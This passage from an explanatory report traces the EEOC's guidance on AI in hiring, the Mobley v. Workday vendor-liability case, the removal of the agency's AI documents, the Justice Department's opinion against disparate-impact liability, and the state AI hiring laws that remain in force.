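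By then Democrats held three of the five seats, so the commission could have approved formal guidance without a Republican vote. The 2023 document had discussed only the employer's liability. The groups particularly wanted the commission to say when vendors themselves are liable, since one vendor's tool may affect applicants at many employers. Less than three months later, the EEOC gave its view on vendors in a court brief.

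### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

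The court dismissed his complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he had not plausibly alleged that Workday was involved enough in finding employees to count as an employment agency. The court let him amend his complaint and add two other theories.

The EEOC supported him on all three in April, in what Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency* described as apparently its first such brief on AI bias. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) took no position on whether Mobley's allegations were true. If they were, it argued, Workday could be:

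- an employment agency, because it screened candidates and referred some of them to employers
- an indirect employer, because it controlled access to jobs at other companies
- an agent, because employers had delegated some hiring decisions to it

For the indirect-employer theory, the EEOC relied on a 1973 case in which a hospital had stopped a male nurse from caring for female patients who wanted to hire him. The hospital could block the nurse's access to the patients even though it did not employ him or control them.

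Workday replied that it only supplied a tool, and that Microsoft does not become a tax preparer when someone works out their taxes in Excel. The EEOC answered that Excel does not decide anything about the taxes, whereas Mobley alleged that Workday's software itself rejected people. The EEOC's answer is good if Mobley can prove that allegation.

Seyfarth Shaw called the EEOC's position novel, while the agency called its theories longstanding. Both descriptions are fair, since the EEOC was applying decades-old theories to a new kind of defendant. The brief also quoted the 2023 document as covering vendors with "significant authority" to act for an employer. The document's wording is only "authority", so the brief described a slightly stricter test than the one employers had read.

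Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not be discriminating intentionally, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. She also saw no reason in the statutes to treat a company that delegates hiring to software differently from one that delegates it to people.

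The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the employment-agency theory, which the EEOC had put first. It allowed the disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability to continue and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. At that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so the ruling established that a vendor can be liable but did not decide whether Workday was.

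In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the legal bar for this was low. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reported that the judge found it enough that Mobley had alleged one common policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system. The law firm DWT (2025) explained that courts examine whether a case can proceed collectively more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

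The case expanded again in June 2026, when Judge Lin allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software rejected people with disabilities through proxies such as employment gaps. The EEOC's 2022 document had described a similar problem with a chatbot. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

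More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break it up. Workday also asked the court to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which it said would include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It says each customer chooses whether to switch the features on. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

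Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. This is a serious practical problem for the method in the 2023 document, since nobody can calculate a selection rate for older applicants without knowing which applicants are older. Workday's point about its customers' settings is stronger now than it was in 2025, when the judge was relying on allegations. If she accepts it, applicants may have to bring their cases one employer at a time. The groups behind the 2024 letter had hoped vendor liability would prevent that. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

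## What did Samuels argue, and what happened to the guidance after her dismissal?

Samuels explained her view of AI most fully in an opening statement of about four minutes at the hearing of 31 January 2023. She thought that the law the EEOC already enforced was the right starting point, but that the agency had a lot to learn about applying it to AI. Just under two years later, President Trump dismissed her, and the agency took both AI documents off its website.

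### Samuels's case

Samuels told the EEOC hearing that the agency supported innovation. She said AI might make employment decisions more efficient and precise, and could even reduce discrimination. But she said employers had to use it legally, without repeating past discrimination or accidentally excluding people.

Samuels described the legal standards as familiar and decades old, giving disparate impact as an example. She pointed to the Uniform Guidelines for how an employer can justify a criterion that has a disparate impact, and thought much of the document "remains relevant and useful today".

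She then raised several questions that she did not try to answer:

- How can employers ensure that the data used to train an algorithm is unbiased and representative?
- Whatever the data, how can anyone track whether an employer is using the algorithm without discriminating?
- How can vendors and employers work together to build non-discrimination into the design and use of a tool?
- How should anyone evaluate a system that draws so many inferences from so much data that even its designers cannot explain it?
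- Do recruitment, screening and the monitoring of employees each need different treatment?

The Title VII document that followed in May covered little of this beyond the employer's responsibility for a vendor's tool. It did not explain how to judge training data or what to do about a tool that nobody understands.

On 28 February 2023 Samuels spoke at a conference of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional body for HR managers. "Technology is not the villain," she said, according to SHRM, and she praised it for letting employers consider thousands of applicants. She told the audience to expect a lot more from the EEOC on AI over the next couple of years. She also warned that meeting the four-fifths rule "doesn't mean that you're off the hook". The EEOC put the same warning in writing less than three months later. Some employers' lawyers found it curious, although Samuels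 had already given it in public.

Samuels also said employers should tell applicants when they will use AI, so that people who need a disability accommodation can ask for one. This was presumably only advice, like the similar suggestion in the 2022 document.

### Where Sonderling and Lucas agreed with her

Samuels thanked Sonderling for his "really thoughtful contributions" shortly before he attacked the witness list in his own statement. They had similar views of the technology. Both thought AI could reduce discrimination, and Sonderling added that it could make workplaces accessible in ways that were "previously unimaginable". He had more confidence in vendors than Samuels did. He said those he had met took discrimination seriously and wanted the EEOC's help while the software was still easy to change. Samuels wanted vendors involved too, but most of her questions were about how to check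 the results.

Lucas was even closer to Samuels on the law. She said Title VII and other civil rights laws already gave strong protection if the EEOC used them fully, and she mentioned revisiting underused provisions. She worried about overregulation but accepted that AI could lead to both intentional and unintentional discrimination. Three years later, as Chair, she asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's rules on unintentional discrimination were constitutional.

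### The removal of the documents

Trump dismissed Samuels and Burrows on 27 January 2025, before their terms ended. No President had done this to an EEOC commissioner before. Only Lucas, whom Trump had made acting Chair, and Kotagal remained, so the commission lost its quorum.

Cullen's *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (2025) reported that the AI documents disappeared from the website the same day. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists the missing documents: the 2022 disability document and its page of tips for workers, the 2023 Title VII document, and a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable technology. The initiative's page also disappeared. In March 2026, only a page on AI and the ADA remained, with a video and broken links, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026).

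Lawyers and advocates often called the guidance "rescinded", but they described only the removal of web pages, without a vote or formal notice. Lucas probably needed neither, because Burrows had issued the documents on her own approval. The commission's Strategic Enforcement Plan for 2024–2028, which names AI in hiring as a priority, stayed in force because only a quorum could change it. That supports the case for the full vote Upturn and its co-signers requested in January 2024. But a vote would probably only have delayed the removal, because the commission has since regained a quorum and withdrawn much older guidance.

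The removal followed Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025, which told agencies to review policies they adopted under President Biden's AI order. Biden signed that order in October 2023, after both documents had come out, so the review did not strictly cover them. Cooley and the National Law Review still connect the removal to Trump's new AI policy, and the timing supports this.

Employers' lawyers told their clients to carry on as before. One of them, Joseph Lockinger, said existing laws still applied to AI, and another, Adam Forman, suggested that employers keep consulting the removed documents. Matthew Scherer, who had represented employers before joining the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought businesses might be as nervous as civil rights advocates, because they rely on informal guidance where courts have not yet ruled.

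### The EEOC stops pursuing disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop recognizing disparate-impact discrimination. In *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias*, Ottaway (2025) reported that experts expected the order to leave enforcement against AI bias mainly to states and private plaintiffs.

On 15 September 2025 the EEOC ordered its field offices to close their disparate-impact charges by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth Shaw. The workers received right-to-sue letters, which let them go to court on their own. The agency also eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, whom it would need if it decided to pursue such cases again.

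Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC defended the policy by calling intentional discrimination "inherently" more egregious. Kotagal, the one remaining Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases.

The EEOC still handles some AI cases. Seyfarth Shaw tells employers that the agency will prioritize charges of intentional discrimination that mention AI. The EEOC could therefore still sue a company that programs its software to reject older women, as iTutorGroup allegedly did, but it is unlikely to act against one whose model learns a pattern that happens to exclude them.

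### The Justice Department's opinion

On 2 February 2026, Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June, the office answered that they were not, in a 25-page reply titled *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

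The office starts from the rule that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race on purpose but allows neutral laws with unequal effects. The government also may not push private employers into discriminating. The office argues that the EEOC's approach does this because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions until the racial balance looks right. Its main example is New Haven's conduct in *Ricci*.

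The office did not conclude that Title VII itself is invalid. Instead, it read the statute narrowly, so that employers are liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It took this idea from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci* and from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Three limits follow:

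1. An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job related. Only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability.
2. The worker must show, from the first complaint onward, that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
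3. The worker must prove that an available alternative would have less impact and serve the employer just as well, including on cost. If its effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's choice stands.

A hiring algorithm would rarely fail this test. The bare correlation that Kim thought too weak to justify a model would probably be enough under the first limit. The second would be hard to meet for a worker who cannot see inside the software. Under the third, an employer could turn down the fairer of Raghavan's two models because it is slightly less accurate.

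The opinion is hard to reconcile with current law. The office now presumes that the diploma requirement and aptitude tests the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs* are job related. As the office recounts, Congress put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer in 1991, and a presumption in the employer's favor removes much of that burden. Under the 1991 law, a worker needs to prove that there is an alternative only if the employer has justified the practice, but the office requires that proof in every case.

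The opinion's argument that the constitutional question is open is stronger. The majority in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide it, and in a 2015 housing case the Court warned that disparate-impact liability without adequate safeguards would raise serious constitutional questions. The opinion is more convincing as a prediction of what the Supreme Court might do than as an account of its past decisions.

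Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance", according to the Justice Department. The opinion binds the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green explains, but not courts. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reported that labor economists and lawyers were warning employers to keep monitoring their selection tools because private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

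The opinion does not mention AI. It cites an appendix to Lucas's request when describing the EEOC's rules, guidance and technical assistance documents. Because it does not reproduce the appendix, it does not show whether the 2023 AI document was listed there. By then the document had been off the website for a year.

The office also did not address age discrimination, because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. The opinion therefore does not cover the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. It also does not cover the ADA's rules on accommodation and screen-out. The 2022 disability document is gone even though the Justice Department's objections do not apply to the law it explained.

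### The former officials' reply

A group of former officials called EEO Leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) names Burrows and Jenny Yang, another former Chair, as members. Samuels was the group's vice president by September, but that doesn't prove she signed the July rebuttal.

The group argued that since 1964 Title VII has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that covers effects as well as motives. It criticized the Justice Department for relying on an opinion by Scalia that no other justice joined, and for offering no evidence that the law pressures employers to make decisions based on race. It also said *Callais* was different because that case concerned the deliberate use of race to draw a voting district.

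The complaint about evidence is a good one. New Haven did discriminate in response to the law, but it lost in court for doing so, which gives other employers a reason not to copy it. The office answers that the incentive exists even where the law punishes those who act on it. That is possible, but we can't tell from one city's exam how often employers respond this way.

The former officials called disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated tools. They warned that the opinion seemed designed to let employers use screening tools, including AI, without validating them. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the Justice Department's opinion ignores what Congress intended in 1991 and would make it easier for employers to exclude capable workers.

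In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) made the case to a wider audience on 2 September. She wrote that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Her example was a 2021 settlement with a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test. Many of the women had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test related to the job.

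Burrows also argued that validation helps employers, who may otherwise pay for software that produces scores that seem reliable but are based on irrelevant data. Even so, she said, companies need a legal reason to check their tools because the market for AI is under intense economic pressure. She conceded that disparate-impact law is "not a complete answer" to badly designed AI.

Samuels's recent writing has been about other topics. *The Trump Administration Continues to Attack the Rights of Federal Workers* (Feldblum, 2026) includes a piece she wrote with Feldblum that covers how federal employees bring discrimination complaints and does not discuss AI.

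### The Uniform Guidelines

The Office of Legal Counsel was especially critical of the Uniform Guidelines, which Samuels had recommended in 2023. It counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document to show criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and concluded that Title VII requires far less. The guidelines are certainly hard for a small business to follow, but that is a reason to simplify them, and they require a validity study only where a procedure has an adverse impact.

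In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency can move quickly. Its draft repealing its advice on criminal records reached the White House on 6 October, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records*, and Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported the repeal on 29 October. Rescinding the hiring guidelines will probably take longer, because that draft is only a proposal, while the one on criminal records was a final rule.

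Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the basis for much of the 2023 AI document, which took its definition of a selection procedure and the four-fifths rule from them. Title VII would still cover any "particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact, and courts could still use statistical tests. But employers would lose the federal government's main instructions for showing that an employment test is valid.

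### Samuels's lawsuit

Samuels sued over her dismissal, arguing that Congress gave commissioners staggered terms to provide "continuity, stability and insulation from political pressure". In late June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's firing of the heads of other independent agencies, abandoning a 91-year-old precedent and making an exception only for the Federal Reserve. Samuels dropped her case on 6 July. Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit* that she said the ruling "leaves me without a viable path forward".

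Samuels's term would have ended on 1 July anyway. In November Trump nominated Matt Zandi, a Justice Department official, to her old seat. Zandi would be the third Republican on a commission with one Democrat (Olson, 2026, *Trump nominates Justice Department official to an EEOC seat*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and their leading senators have vowed not to confirm Trump's nominees to the EEOC.

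### What still applies

Title VII, the ADA and the age discrimination law remain in force, and workers can sue under all three. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* adds that some states have recently strengthened their own disparate-impact laws. The state rules on AI differ a good deal, however:

- California applies disparate impact to automated hiring tools and can hold vendors liable as employers' agents. Employers must keep records for four years, and evidence that they tested for bias is relevant to a claim.
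- Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell applicants and employees about it.
- Texas forbids only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent.

If a model rejects an applicant in Texas because of an unintended pattern, the applicant would therefore have to sue privately under federal law, without the EEOC's help. Applicants elsewhere have more legal options, but enforcement can be weak. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since 2023, yet a state audit found that the city received only two complaints in two years. The auditors looked at 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.
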